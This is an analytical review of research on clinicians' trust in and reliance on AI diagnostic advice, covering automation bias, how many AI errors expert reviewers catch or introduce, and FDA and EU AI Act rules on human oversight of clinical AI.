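*Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* (Gomez, Smith and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment in which clinicians seemed to follow advice they trusted less. The 121 participants, who all treated patients remotely, read eight cases, each with a photograph of the patient's throat. For the first four, they had the Centor score, an established checklist that estimates the chance of strep throat from the patient's age, symptoms and signs. For the other four, they had a diagnosis from a mock AI system, which was always right and was supported by accuracy figures, a list of factors or similar cases.

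| What clinicians saw | Agreement: patients with strep | Agreement: patients without strep | Trust (1 to 7) | Patients without strep sent for a test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centor score | 10% | 75% | 4.95 | 30% |
| AI with accuracy figures | 62% | 77% | 4.65 | 45% |
| AI with factor list | 60% | 65% | 4.62 | 51% |
| AI with similar cases | 62% | 90% | 4.82 | 40% |

Overall, the clinicians' diagnoses matched the Centor score 42% of the time and the AI 63% to 76% of the time. Yet they reported less trust in the AI than in the score, except in the group that saw similar cases, where the difference could be due to chance. Gomez and colleagues conclude that the AI influenced people who felt they didn't trust it.

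Much of the difference in agreement probably comes from how the two tools presented their advice. The AI's output was "positive" or "negative", whereas the Centor score gave a probability. For patients who did have strep, that probability was only 11% to 17%, but Gomez and colleagues counted it as advice to diagnose strep. A clinician who sees a 15% chance of strep and answers "no strep" therefore counts as disagreeing with the score, even though her answer is consistent with that probability. Agreement was much more similar among patients without strep, for whom both tools clearly gave the same advice.

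The two groups of clinicians that trusted the AI less sent more of the patients without strep for a confirmatory test. They may have accepted the AI's diagnosis as the best guess available and then arranged to verify it. The tests were unnecessary in hindsight, but the clinicians could not have known that the AI was always right.

In a pilot study published in October 2026, Choudhury and colleagues asked 59 nurses and nine physicians to judge 21 short invented cases each. The AI's recommendation was wrong in 11 of the cases. Participants accepted half of the wrong recommendations and rejected about 16% of the right ones, even though they rated their trust in the wrong ones 0.77 points lower on a seven-point scale. They made the right choice 66% of the time, compared with 48% if they had accepted every recommendation and 52% if they had rejected every one.

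The average trust ratings can't show that people noticed something was wrong and went along with it anyway. Suppose everyone who accepts a recommendation rates her trust in it as 5, and everyone who rejects one rates it as 3. With the acceptance rates in the study, average trust would be about 4.7 for right recommendations and 4.0 for wrong ones. That is close to the difference the researchers found, but nobody in the example accepts advice she distrusts. The average is lower for wrong recommendations because more people reject them, while those who are fooled still rate their trust as 5. Choudhury and colleagues acknowledge that their results don't show individuals recognising errors before accepting them.

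Nurses who recognise bad AI advice but follow it anyway may need more authority or time, while those who don't recognise it need a better way to check. The scoping review *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* suggests that recognising bad advice is the problem. Across the studies it covers, clinicians' attitudes to AI, including trust, consistently predicted whether they accepted its advice, but clinicians often couldn't tell right advice from wrong. The lay people studied by Irons and colleagues had similar trouble. Those given written explanations trusted them as much as others trusted the full article, but caught far fewer wrong answers.

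### How trust changes with use

Trust can drop suddenly when an AI makes a mistake. In Choudhury's study, the first four recommendations were right and the fifth was wrong. In one of the two sets of cases, average trust rose from 5.0 to 5.4 over the first four and then fell to 3.6 on the fifth. Participants gave each rating before they learned whether the recommendation was right, so they must have reacted to the case itself and not to news that the system had failed. Even so, 28 of the 68 accepted the fifth recommendation.

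It is less clear whether errors did lasting damage to trust. By the last case, average trust was 3.2 in one set and 4.3 in the other, but the sets contained different patients and only one had a time limit. When the recommendation was right again at the 17th case, after many errors, 53 of 68 participants still took it. Choudhury and colleagues cite other experiments in which people reacted especially strongly to a system's failures and were slow to trust it again. If clinicians behave the same way, they may keep ignoring a tool that their hospital introduced too early, even after its developers have fixed it.

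Repeated agreement with a system increases experts' trust in it. One psychologist in Kelly and colleagues' study said, "I trust it more because I agree with it, or it agrees with me", and then wondered whether they might both be wrong. Once the psychologists trusted the system, a disagreement made them pause but didn't end their trust. Kelly and colleagues warn that early agreement may encourage *confirmation bias*, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes.

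The developers trained the model on the treatments that the clinic's own psychologists chose for earlier patients, and the five participants made up more than half of the clinic's screening team. The model would therefore tend to agree with them even where the clinic habitually made mistakes. To learn whether the model is right, the clinic would have to find out how patients fared after treatment.

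The psychologists had better reason to trust the system when it pointed them to something they could look up. One invented patient was afraid of bridges and heights but had low scores on all the questionnaires. Several psychologists overlooked his answer that he had a phobia until they saw it in the explanation for the prediction.

Experts can also learn about a system's weaknesses before they use it. Ewals and colleagues gave 20 radiologists from seven Dutch hospitals a tutorial on an AI that finds lung nodules, small spots that may be cancer, and estimates whether they are malignant. The tutorial's examples included false alarms and nodules that the AI had missed. Afterwards, the radiologists' average score on an 11-question test of what the AI could and couldn't do rose from 5.7 to 8.6, while their trust didn't change significantly.

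This result is encouraging for anyone who fears that admitting a tool's faults will put people off. It also shows why trust scores alone are a poor test of training, since by that measure the tutorial would have seemed to achieve nothing. The radiologists' understanding didn't improve any further when they went on to assess seven scans with the AI, so experience was no substitute for the tutorial, at least in the short term.

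### Whether explanations raise trust

During those seven scans, half of the radiologists saw only the AI's findings and its confidence. The other half also saw an explanation that described each nodule, including its size and edge shape. Trust fell significantly in the group that saw explanations but not in the other group. Some radiologists had noticed that nodules with similar descriptions got different estimates of malignancy, and they couldn't see why.

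Ewals and colleagues suggest that the fall may have been appropriate, since the AI's performance may well have been inconsistent. However, two expert radiologists had written the descriptions, not the AI, and the participants didn't know this. The mismatch was therefore as much a reason to doubt the descriptions as to doubt the estimate. The AI could have been responding to something real in the scan that the descriptions left out.

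Lower trust didn't clearly change what the radiologists did. Across both groups, they changed the number of nodules in 27 of 140 assessments, the estimated chance of cancer in 32 and the follow-up advice in 12, with no significant difference between the groups. Correct follow-up advice rose from 94 to 100 of the 140 assessments. Groups of ten are too small to rule out a moderate difference in reliance. All the scans came from patients with lung cancer, so the study couldn't show whether the AI would lead radiologists to worry healthy people.

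Other studies have found mixed effects of explanations on trust. Rosenbacke, Melhus and colleagues (2024), in *How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians' Trust*, reviewed ten studies published up to March 2023. Explanations raised clinicians' trust in five, had no clear effect in three, and could either raise or lower it in two. Clear, clinically relevant explanations tended to raise trust, while complicated or contradictory ones lowered it.

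Counting studies gives only a rough picture. One of the five asked 295 physicians in Taiwan about their attitudes, and another asked pathologists whether the explanations had increased their trust. Both are closer to the survey by Darla and colleagues than to an experiment. One of the three studies without a clear effect used 13 radiologists' confidence as a stand-in for their trust. Rosenbacke and colleagues judged the risk of bias to be at least moderate in all ten studies.

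One of the two mixed studies is more informative because it also looked at mistakes. Clinicians who prescribe chemotherapy were more inclined to accept recommendations that came with explanations, but the explanations didn't help them identify wrong recommendations. The same team had earlier found that clinicians sometimes skipped explanations or used them only to confirm what they already thought. None of the ten studies tried to establish how much trust was warranted. That depends on the AI's accuracy, which few of them reported.

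The scoping review on AI-assisted decisions is somewhat more hopeful. It concludes that explanations often increased trust in accurate systems and reduced it in error-prone ones, but sometimes led clinicians to accept wrong advice. More experienced clinicians tended to trust AI less than junior ones, who have more to gain from help. Trust can therefore be about right for a group as a whole while its members still trust the wrong recommendations.

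Some of the writers Blackman and Veerapen discuss think clinicians don't need explanations from a tool if they are satisfied that it is accurate and reliable. This is reasonable when a hospital is deciding whether to buy the tool, but it doesn't help a clinician decide whether to accept a particular answer.

### Can a scientist trust an AI at all?

All these studies assume that a person can trust an AI. Bruynseels, Asveld and van den Hoven (2025), in *Foundation models for research*, argue that scientists should only rely on it, not trust it. They discuss foundation models, which are large models trained on broad collections of data and used for many tasks. These models include AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins.

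No scientist can check everything herself, so she has to depend on other people's results. Philosophers disagree about what turns such dependence into trust. Annette Baier holds that trusting someone means depending on their goodwill, which is why a person you trust can betray you, not just disappoint you. Katherine Hawley sets a weaker condition, that you believe someone has a commitment to do something and rely on them to meet it. Passengers can trust a pilot who has no particular feelings about them, because anyone who takes the job is committed to landing the plane safely.

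Bruynseels and colleagues would reserve trust for people and the organisations they work in. They put AI models and agents in the same category as a thermometer, which has neither goodwill nor commitments, so a wrong reading is a failure but doesn't wrong anyone. Their main, practical reason is that responsibility has to rest with someone who can answer for a mistake. If a laboratory publishes a false result and blames an AI for betraying its trust, the AI can't answer to the journal or compensate anyone.

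But they don't think a foundation model is just a complicated thermometer. Its developers chose the data, which came from experiments by scientists who had to trust one another. A biologist who relies on a predicted protein structure is also trusting the people who measured the structures in the training data.

One reply is that people do talk about trusting technology. *Prescribing a dose of transparency* describes a study of rare-disease diagnosis in which participants recognised two kinds of trust: one between patients, clinicians and developers, and another in the technology's reliability and accuracy. The finding doesn't settle much, because Bruynseels and colleagues could accept it and call the second kind reliance.

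A better reply uses a theory of trust that doesn't require goodwill. Kelly and colleagues describe one by Jacovi and others, in which trust in an AI resembles a contract. The user accepts a risk on the understanding that the system will behave in a certain way, for example by reaching a known accuracy for a certain kind of patient. The system can break this contract without intending anything. The user may believe the system will behave as expected because its reasoning makes sense to her (*intrinsic* trust) or because it has done well in tests (*extrinsic* trust).

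But somebody has to offer the contract. If a developer states that a model is 95% accurate for adults with pneumonia, the developer has made the commitment, so on Hawley's account the user trusts the developer rather than the model. This reply is stronger for general models, which scientists use for questions that no developer has tested. A scientist may then depend on an answer with no human commitment behind it. Whether to call this trust is partly a matter of definition, but she has more reason to check an answer that nobody has vouched for.

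The dispute makes little difference to the experiments on trust, because their questionnaires mostly measure whether people expect a system to perform well, which Bruynseels and colleagues would call a judgement of its reliability. It matters more for concerns other than performance. The five dimensions of trust that Ai2 drew from its interviews with scientists include privacy and accountability, which are about what people will do with a scientist's data and who will answer for mistakes.

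Google DeepMind first released AlphaFold 3 without its source code, and academics objected to depending on a large company for a model they couldn't fully examine. Some began work on more open alternatives, and the company released the code six months later. The release didn't make the predictions more accurate, but outsiders could now check how the program worked instead of relying on the company's account.

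## How many errors expert review catches

Scientists and clinicians review many of an AI's answers before anyone acts on them. The number of errors left after review depends on how often the AI is wrong, how many of its wrong answers the reviewers correct, and how many of its right answers they change to wrong ones.

### The errors that remain

Call the AI's error rate e. Suppose the reviewer corrects a share d of the wrong answers and turns a share f of the right answers into wrong ones. Then:

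error rate after review = e(1 − d) + (1 − e)f

The first part is the AI's mistakes that she left in place, and the second is the mistakes she added.

If the AI is wrong 10% of the time, 1,000 answers contain 100 mistakes. A reviewer who corrects 15.8% of them and never changes a right answer to a wrong one leaves about 84, so the error rate falls only to 8.4%. A reviewer who corrects 80% leaves 20. If she also changes 2% of the 900 right answers to wrong ones, she adds 18 mistakes, which brings the total to 38 and the error rate to 3.8%, with nearly half of the remaining mistakes introduced by her.

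The share of errors that reviewers correct, d, is usually lower than the share they detect, because a physician who doubts a diagnosis, for example, may replace it with another wrong one. Many experiments measure only detection, and few report how many right answers reviewers changed to wrong ones.

### Finding planted errors

The 15.8% figure comes from a September 2026 study of junior clinicians in *npj Digital Medicine*. Ashoo reports that the clinicians found that share of the hallucinations in medical information written by GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, while working through simulated encounters. About 13% of the clinicians found none, and detection was no better when the stakes were higher. More experienced doctors might do better. But 8.4% is an optimistic estimate of what would still be wrong after these clinicians' review, because it assumes they would correct every error they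 detected and introduce no new ones.

Radiologists did far better at checking radiology reports. *Agentic artificial intelligence in radiology workflow* describes a test by Gertz and colleagues, who planted omissions, insertions, spelling mistakes and left-right confusions in a set of 200 reports. Senior radiologists caught 89.3% of the errors, and a group of less senior specialists and trainees caught 80.0%.

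Proofreading a report is very different from checking its medical facts. If a report describes a fracture in the left wrist and concludes that the right one is broken, a careful reader can spot the mistake without any other source. An invented side effect of a real drug may contradict nothing on the page, so the reader has to know it is wrong or look it up. A detection rate of 80% is therefore realistic for proofreading, but it would be rash to assume the same rate for medical facts.

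People who flag many false answers may also flag many correct ones. In *Integrating AI into clinical education*, 137 general practice trainees checked answers from ChatGPT-4o. Their average *sensitivity index*, which compares how often people flag false answers with how often they flag correct ones, was 0.39. Guessing gives a score of 0. Someone who scores 0.39 and flags 58% of the false answers will also flag about 42% of the correct ones.

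### What error-free advice can show

Qazi and colleagues (2026) looked at the whole diagnosis in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. They gave 44 physicians in Pakistan 75 minutes to work through six written cases. All had taken a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output. They could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations along with their usual resources. For half of the physicians, the researchers had put serious errors into the recommendations for three of the cases.

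| | Error-free recommendations | Errors in three of six |
|---|---|---|
| Average score for diagnostic reasoning | 84.9% | 73.3% |
| Right diagnosis ranked first | 90.5% | 76.1% |

If both groups did equally well on the three unaltered cases, the whole gap comes from the three altered ones. In those cases, physicians offered bad advice must have got about 62% of diagnoses right, compared with about 90% for physicians offered good advice. The effect on those who read the bad advice was probably larger, since only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician, a digest of medical research.

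Like the mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, the trial compared wrong advice with right advice, so it can't show whether the physicians would have done better without AI. If physicians on their own would have got 62% of those three cases right, the wrong advice did no harm and the right advice accounts for the whole gap, but if they would have got 90% right, the wrong advice accounts for all of it. The trial also doesn't give a value for d, since a physician who reached the right diagnosis may have caught the error or may never have opened the recommendation.

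Ashoo writes that the course made no difference to automation bias. The trial can't show that either, because every participant had taken it.

In a Spanish experiment, *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026) had 13 family doctors hold 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients. An AI assistant listened and suggested diagnoses, but in some consultations the doctor couldn't see them. When the AI's main suggestion was wrong, doctors gave a matching diagnosis 55.8% of the time if they could see it and 38.8% of the time if they couldn't.

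Judging by the hidden suggestions, most of the matching errors would probably have happened even if the doctors hadn't seen the AI's suggestions. The AI's only input was the conversation between doctor and patient, so if a doctor failed to ask an important question, she and the AI could make the same error. The remaining difference of 17 points could be due to chance (p = 0.09), though the study was too small to rule out a serious effect.

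### Does the final decision improve?

A reviewer can miss many of an AI's errors and still make better decisions with its help, if its advice is good often enough. But in the best-known early test, *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024), physicians with GPT-4 did little better than those without it, and both groups did much worse than GPT-4 alone. Access to GPT-4 raised physicians' scores by an estimated 2 points (95% confidence interval −4 to 8).

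Two features of the trial may have favored GPT-4 over the physicians. Answers earned points for listing evidence for and against each diagnosis and for suggesting next steps, which rewarded the full written answers that language models produce easily. The researchers had also refined the prompt they used when they tested GPT-4 on its own, while the physicians who used GPT-4 had to write their own prompts.

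Later trials have been more favourable. *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care* describes one in which 92 physicians decided how to manage patients in five written cases. Those with GPT-4 scored 6.5 points higher and took about two minutes longer per case. In the Spanish simulation, doctors gave up to three diagnoses per consultation, and the right one was among them in 74.6% of consultations with the AI and 62.3% without it. But the doctors without AI weren't allowed to look anything up, which probably made the benefit look larger than it would be in real practice. The paper's affiliations also include the company that makes the assistant.

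*Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology* reports a trial in which people using a language model did better than either people or the model alone, which is rare. The 68 students diagnosed three written cases, and half of them could use ChatGPT-4o. The students with access ranked the right diagnosis first 77.5% of the time, compared with 32.4% for the other students and 71.6% for ChatGPT's own first suggestions.

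The 34 students with ChatGPT made 102 diagnoses. ChatGPT was wrong in 29 of them, so e is 28%. The students gave the right diagnosis in 14 of those 29 cases, so d is 48%. They gave a wrong diagnosis in 8 of the 73 cases where ChatGPT was right, so f is 11%. Putting these published figures into the formula gives an error rate of about 22.5%.

The students did better than ChatGPT overall because of one case, a 20-year-old woman with rheumatoid arthritis. ChatGPT put the right diagnosis first for only 6 of the 34 students. It usually suggested juvenile idiopathic arthritis, which by definition begins in childhood or early adolescence. Using ChatGPT, 18 students diagnosed her correctly. In the other two cases combined, ChatGPT was right 67 times out of 68 and the students 61 times.

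However, 25 of the students had diagnosed the woman correctly before they consulted ChatGPT. Its advice lowered the number to 18, although the students outperformed ChatGPT. Two students asked it about the age limit for the juvenile disease and then kept their original answer. This was an excellent check because it took one question and relied on a fact they could compare with the case.

The trial shows that students working with ChatGPT can outperform either alone, but the result depends heavily on the choice of cases. If all three cases had been like the other two, ChatGPT alone would have scored highest. None of these trials used the strongest models of late 2026, which would probably leave the students less to correct.

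### Results from screening and primary care

Experts and AI have worked well together in Swedish breast screening. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers and colleagues, January 2026) reports a randomised trial with about 106,000 women. In one group, two radiologists read each mammogram without AI, as is usual. In the other, an AI system scored each mammogram for cancer risk, and the score determined whether one or two radiologists read it. The system also marked suspicious areas for them.

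Screening detected 80.5% of cancers with AI and 73.8% without it, so AI reduced the share of cancers missed by about a quarter, with no more false alarms. Cancers diagnosed between screenings were 12% less common with AI, though this could be due to chance. Interim results had shown that AI cut the radiologists' reading workload by 44%.

This trial gives much better evidence of benefit than a test with a few written cases, because researchers screened real women and followed them afterwards. But it compared two ways of organising screening and had no group in which the AI decided alone. It therefore doesn't show how often radiologists corrected the AI, or whether they made its decisions better or worse.

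Evidence from primary care in Africa is harder to interpret. At Penda Health, a Kenyan clinic network, a language model comments on clinicians' notes during consultations. Clinicians draft a plan, read the comments and decide what to change, so they are the last check on both their own mistakes and the AI's. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support* (2025) reports that clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it.

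*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a later randomised trial at the same network, which compared patients of 52 clinicians who had the tool with patients of 51 who didn't. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients with the tool and 2.0% without it. Failure included returning with unresolved symptoms, needing emergency care or suffering harm. After adjustment for differences between clinicians and clinics, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher.

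The trial was large enough to detect a halving of treatment failures but could easily have missed a smaller benefit. Experts who reviewed 2,000 records did rate the diagnoses, notes and treatment plans more highly when clinicians had used the tool.

Clinicians often failed to act on good advice. The tool showed a red alert when it detected a critical problem in the clinician's notes. A panel of family physicians reviewed 1,000 of these alerts and judged the advice definitely or mostly safe and appropriate in 92%. The clinicians followed the advice fully in 20% of cases, partly in 57% and not at all in 23%. The panel considered their response justified in only 28%.

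An earlier study of the tool seems to show that clinicians followed harmful advice more often than helpful advice. In Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, physicians reviewed 1,469 consultations from 2024. They found potentially harmful recommendations in 115, and in 67 of these (58%) the final notes contained at least part of the harmful advice. Clinicians used the AI's advice to reduce risk in only 22% of the cases where it could have helped.

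The comparison is less alarming than it looks because, when the researchers reviewed the recommendations with major safety concerns, they found that most involved omissions, such as endorsing a wrong treatment the clinician had already written down. In those cases, a clinician who ignored the AI and changed nothing would appear to have followed its harmful advice. Clinicians made no changes in response to the AI in 62% of consultations, and a general reluctance to revise their notes would help explain both figures. Follow-up reviews found no patients harmed by the advice.

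### When reviewers disagree about the benefit

The Kenyan studies relied heavily on experts who read records. In *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*, Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026) point out that such experts can't account for anything the clinician missed or didn't write down. So in two Nigerian clinics, they had a physician examine each patient after a health worker with a three-year diploma had. The health worker wrote a care plan and revised it after reading a language model's comments. The physician then rated both versions without being told which was which. Only the physician's own plan affected the patient's care.

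The physicians found an error in 64% of the original plans. The rate was about one percentage point lower after revision with the AI's comments, a difference that could be due to chance. Academic doctors also judged the written plans for 59 patients, who were chosen because the physicians had reported serious harm or large changes between versions. The academic doctors found an error rate 16 percentage points lower in the revised plans than in the originals, but the on-site physicians' ratings for the same patients showed no significant improvement.

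Much of the disagreement concerned patients with high blood pressure. The academic doctors viewed the extra treatment the AI recommended more favourably than the on-site physicians did. The academic doctors may have better understood the long-term danger, or the on-site physicians may have had good reason to doubt that a particular patient would benefit. The evidence on laboratory tests was less ambiguous. After the AI's comments, health workers added 27 tests for anaemia and 15 for urinary tract infection, and only one test in each group was positive.

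Abaluck and colleagues also used GPT-5 to sort the AI's recommendations by whether they would bring a health worker's plan closer to the physician's. The table gives the share that health workers followed, calculated from the averages per patient.

| Type of recommendation | Closer to the physician's plan | Further from the physician's plan |
|---|---|---|
| Prescriptions | 52% | 35% |
| Laboratory tests | 48% | 45% |
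| Advice for the patient | 34% | 11% |
| Symptoms and examination | 24% | 23% |
| All recommendations | 37% | 34% |

The bottom row understates how well health workers could tell good advice from bad. Many of the helpful recommendations were about recording symptoms and examination findings, and the workers seldom acted on that kind. They were noticeably more selective about prescriptions and patient advice, but did little better than chance on laboratory tests.

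The health workers weren't aware of much of this. They reported an AI error in only 0.5% of consultations, though having to explain each error may have discouraged reports. They said the AI helped them provide better care in 95% of consultations.

Even good advice can lead to a mistake. In one case, the AI recommended waiting for a positive malaria test before starting treatment. The health worker deleted the test from the plan but kept the malaria drug.

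### Why the results differ

The rarer errors are, the more answers a reviewer has to read to find one. A reviewer who corrects 80% of mistakes needs to read about 12 or 13 answers per correction if the AI is wrong 10% of the time, but 125 if it is wrong 1% of the time, which takes about two hours at one minute per answer. Qazi's physicians faced planted errors in half of their cases, so their results, like those of the mammography experiment, don't show how well people catch rare errors.

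One remedy is to direct the reviewer's attention. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a trial in which 72 physicians saw ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations for six cases, three with deliberate errors. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on standard tests and a traffic light for each recommendation, based on ratings from three other language models. They scored 7.6 points higher than the other half. This is promising, but if the other models made the same mistake as ChatGPT, the light could be green for a wrong recommendation.

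Reviewers need time to consult evidence. The rheumatology students with ChatGPT took 505 seconds per case, compared with 287 for those without it. The physicians in the trial of treatment decisions also took longer with AI. Some of their improvement might have come from thinking about the case for longer, although the rheumatology students had to answer each case twice, which would have added time anyway.

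Skill helps most when the reviewer knows something relevant to the AI's mistake. In Kenya, the language model once read "FGC" in a patient's notes as "female genital circumcision". The clinician had meant "fair general condition" and needed no advanced training to catch the error. The students Teng and colleagues studied had much less chance of rejecting a misleading explanation of a disease they hadn't learned about.

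Independent evidence can make up for some lack of skill. A radiologist can examine the spot an AI marks on a mammogram. This may help explain why AI worked better in Swedish screening than in the experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, where radiologists saw only a suggested rating. The much higher error rate in that experiment could also explain the difference. Physicians in the study by Xu and colleagues had no patient history or further tests to consult when they reviewed skin photographs.

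More information doesn't always solve the problem. Abaluck and colleagues replaced the health workers' notes on symptoms and examination with the physicians' notes and asked the AI for new comments. Its laboratory test recommendations moved somewhat closer to the physicians' choices, but it still made more than one recommendation per patient that would have moved the plan further from the physicians' plan.

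### When a reviewer makes the AI less accurate

Review improves the AI's accuracy only if the reviewer corrects more wrong answers than she spoils right ones:

e × d > (1 − e) × f

The reviewer who corrects 80% of errors and spoils 2% of right answers lowers the error rate only if the AI is wrong more than about 2.4% of the time. If a new version of the AI is wrong only 1% of the time, then in 1,000 answers she corrects 8 of the 10 mistakes but adds about 20, which leaves about 22. Her review now more than doubles the error rate, even though she is as good a reviewer as before.

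Checking can also lower the accuracy of an AI that makes many mistakes. The general practice trainees' checking lowered ChatGPT-4o's overall accuracy slightly, from 80.8% to 80.1%. On questions about professional practice, it lowered accuracy from 57.0% to 44.2%. The trainees had many errors to correct on those questions, but they must have changed at least 22% of the AI's right answers to wrong ones.

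*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), a meta-analysis of 106 experiments, found that on average people with AI did better than people alone but worse than the better of the two alone. The combination tended to beat both when people were better than the AI, but adding a person tended to lower performance when the AI was better. The experiments covered many kinds of task and older AI systems, so the average can't predict the result for a particular hospital, but it is a good reason not to assume that review always helps.

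A reviewer who is less accurate than the AI overall can still reduce its errors if she overrides it selectively. Suppose an AI chooses the right prescription 95% of the time and a nurse working alone would do so 70% of the time. If she replaced every prescription with her own choice, the error rate would rise from 5% to 30%. But if she intervenes only when she has a specific reason, such as an allergy missing from the record, she might correct 20% of the AI's errors and replace 0.5% of its right answers with wrong ones. The error rate would then fall to about 4.5%.

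Counting all errors equally can also give the wrong answer about whether review is worthwhile. If the 8 mistakes that a reviewer corrects would have killed patients and the 20 she adds cause only unnecessary blood tests, her review is well worth having even though it adds more errors than it removes.

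## Expert review as a form of oversight

Lawmakers, medical boards and journals rely on experts to catch an AI's mistakes. In the United States, for example, a program that lets clinicians review the basis of its recommendations may not count as a medical device.

### The American test

Congress set the test in the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the Food and Drug Administration, which regulates medical devices, currently reads it. Software for clinicians falls outside the definition of a device if it meets all four criteria:

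1. Its purpose does not include acquiring, processing or analysing a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test device, or a pattern or signal from equipment such as a heart monitor.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a patient's record or a clinical guideline.
3. It supports or provides recommendations to a health professional about preventing, diagnosing or treating a disease.
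4. It enables the professional to review the basis for the recommendations independently, and the intent is not for her to rely primarily on them when deciding about a patient.

The exemption depends partly on the kind of data the software analyses, not on how easy the output is to check. A tool that circles a suspicious spot on a mammogram is a device because it analyses an image, even though a radiologist can check the spot in seconds. Checking a drug recommendation based on the patient's written record could take an hour of reading, yet the program that makes it may be exempt.

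The FDA revised its guidance twice in January 2026, and the January 29 version is current. The 2022 version required software to offer a list of options, but the FDA now tolerates a single recommendation if only one option is clinically appropriate. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) points out that the FDA doesn't explain how a developer should decide whether only one option is appropriate. The physician whose patient took warfarin received one recommendation, to switch to a newer drug. If staying on warfarin was also reasonable, the developer couldn't count on this exception.

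The revision also moved the limit on urgent decisions to the fourth criterion, on the grounds that a clinician in a hurry is unlikely to have time to review anything. Software that estimates a patient's general risk of a heart attack or stroke can escape regulation, but not if it predicts one in the next 24 hours. The FDA adds that automation bias grows when people have to act quickly. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026), a law firm's commentary, objects that the FDA cites only a 2004 paper to support this. The complaint about the citation is fair, but newer experiments, including the one in which radiologists followed made-up mammogram ratings, show that the general concern about automation bias is sound. These experiments don't isolate the effect of urgency.

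To meet the fourth criterion, the FDA recommends that developers describe the software's purpose, its inputs, the data behind it and the results of validation studies. It also recommends that the output show relevant facts about the patient, including missing data, and how the software's logic applied to that patient. A program that matches patients to a guideline can do this accurately because it displays the rule it used, but a language model can give the same explanation without having used the rule. Covington's lawyers noted that the January 6 version of the guidance did not directly address how AI products could meet the criteria.

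The test also concerns what the developer intends, and a developer can satisfy it without showing that clinicians catch errors. In the FDA's examples of exempt software, the clinician "is expected to have sufficient time and training". The FDA says some developers may need to test usability, but a usability test may not show whether people would reject wrong advice on a screen they understand.

More specific rules may follow. In August 2026, the FDA (2026) asked for comments on a discussion paper about devices that use generative AI. According to Applied Clinical Trials' *FDA Seeks Public Input on Regulatory Framework for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the paper proposes judging risk by how independently a system acts and how much harm a wrong output could do. Tools for patients might need stricter controls, because people without medical training are less likely to notice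 errors. Taylor's *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (2026) reports that the agency plans to draft guidance on generative AI over the coming year.

### The European duty

European law makes human oversight a duty for AI systems it classes as high-risk, which include many medical devices. The current wording is in the European Commission's *Article 14*, part of the EU's AI Act. Developers must design such systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The people in charge must be able to:

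- understand what the system can and can't do, and watch for malfunctions
- remain aware of automation bias, which the article mentions by name
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or override its output
- stop the system safely

Awareness of automation bias is a weak requirement. Despite their training, the physicians in the trial by Qazi and colleagues did much worse with wrong recommendations than with right ones. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, argues that the Act focuses on developers and neglects design and context as causes of automation bias. For example, a developer can put a warning on the screen, but the hospital decides how much time a radiologist has for each patient.

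The hospital also has duties. The European Commission's *Article 26* requires organisations that use high-risk AI to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the necessary support. That support could include time, but the rule doesn't set a minimum. The Act doesn't require two people to confirm a diagnosis, but it has such a rule for systems that identify people remotely, for example by their faces. At least two competent people must separately confirm the match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border control.

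None of these oversight duties applies yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted in July, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses listed in one annex of the Act, such as remote identification, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws. Morgan Lewis' *Recent EU and UK Medical Devices Developments* (2026) confirms that medical devices have until the later date.

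Systems already on the market by then will be covered only if their design changes significantly afterwards, although those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. A private clinic could therefore buy a diagnostic system in July 2028 and use it unchanged for years without the developer ever having to meet Article 14. The same regulation also softened a duty to train staff, so organisations must now take measures to help their staff understand AI but no longer have to ensure that they understand it well enough.

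The rules for AI-enabled medical devices may change again before 2028. Taylor Wessing's *Update AI enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk* (2026) describes a December 2025 proposal to make medical device law the main framework for them. Team-NB, which represents organisations that certify devices, explains in *Artificial intelligence council parliament agree to simplify and streamline rules* that the AI Act's requirements still apply directly to these devices for now.

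### Who answers for a mistake

Professional rules place responsibility on the person who uses the AI. Ashoo quotes a 2024 policy from the Federation of State Medical Boards, which represents the bodies that license American doctors: "The physician is ultimately responsible for the use of AI". The Federation accepts that a physician may be unable to explain how a complex system reached its recommendation, but says she must still be able to justify her decision.

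Making a doctor responsible for decisions she bases on AI advice is workable if she can justify them from the patient's record and the medical literature, as she would if a colleague had given the advice. It also gives patients someone to hold to account. But it doesn't give her more time or better evidence. If a hospital gives her 30 seconds to approve each AI-written prescription, being responsible won't make her much more likely to notice a fatal dose. The hospital should share the responsibility because it set the time limit.

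The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors, whose recommendations many medical journals follow, has advised since 2023 against listing chatbots as authors, because they can't be responsible for the accuracy and integrity of the work. Under its recommendations, authors must disclose their use of AI and take responsibility for everything they submit. The AI Act adds little here, since it exempts systems developed solely for scientific research.

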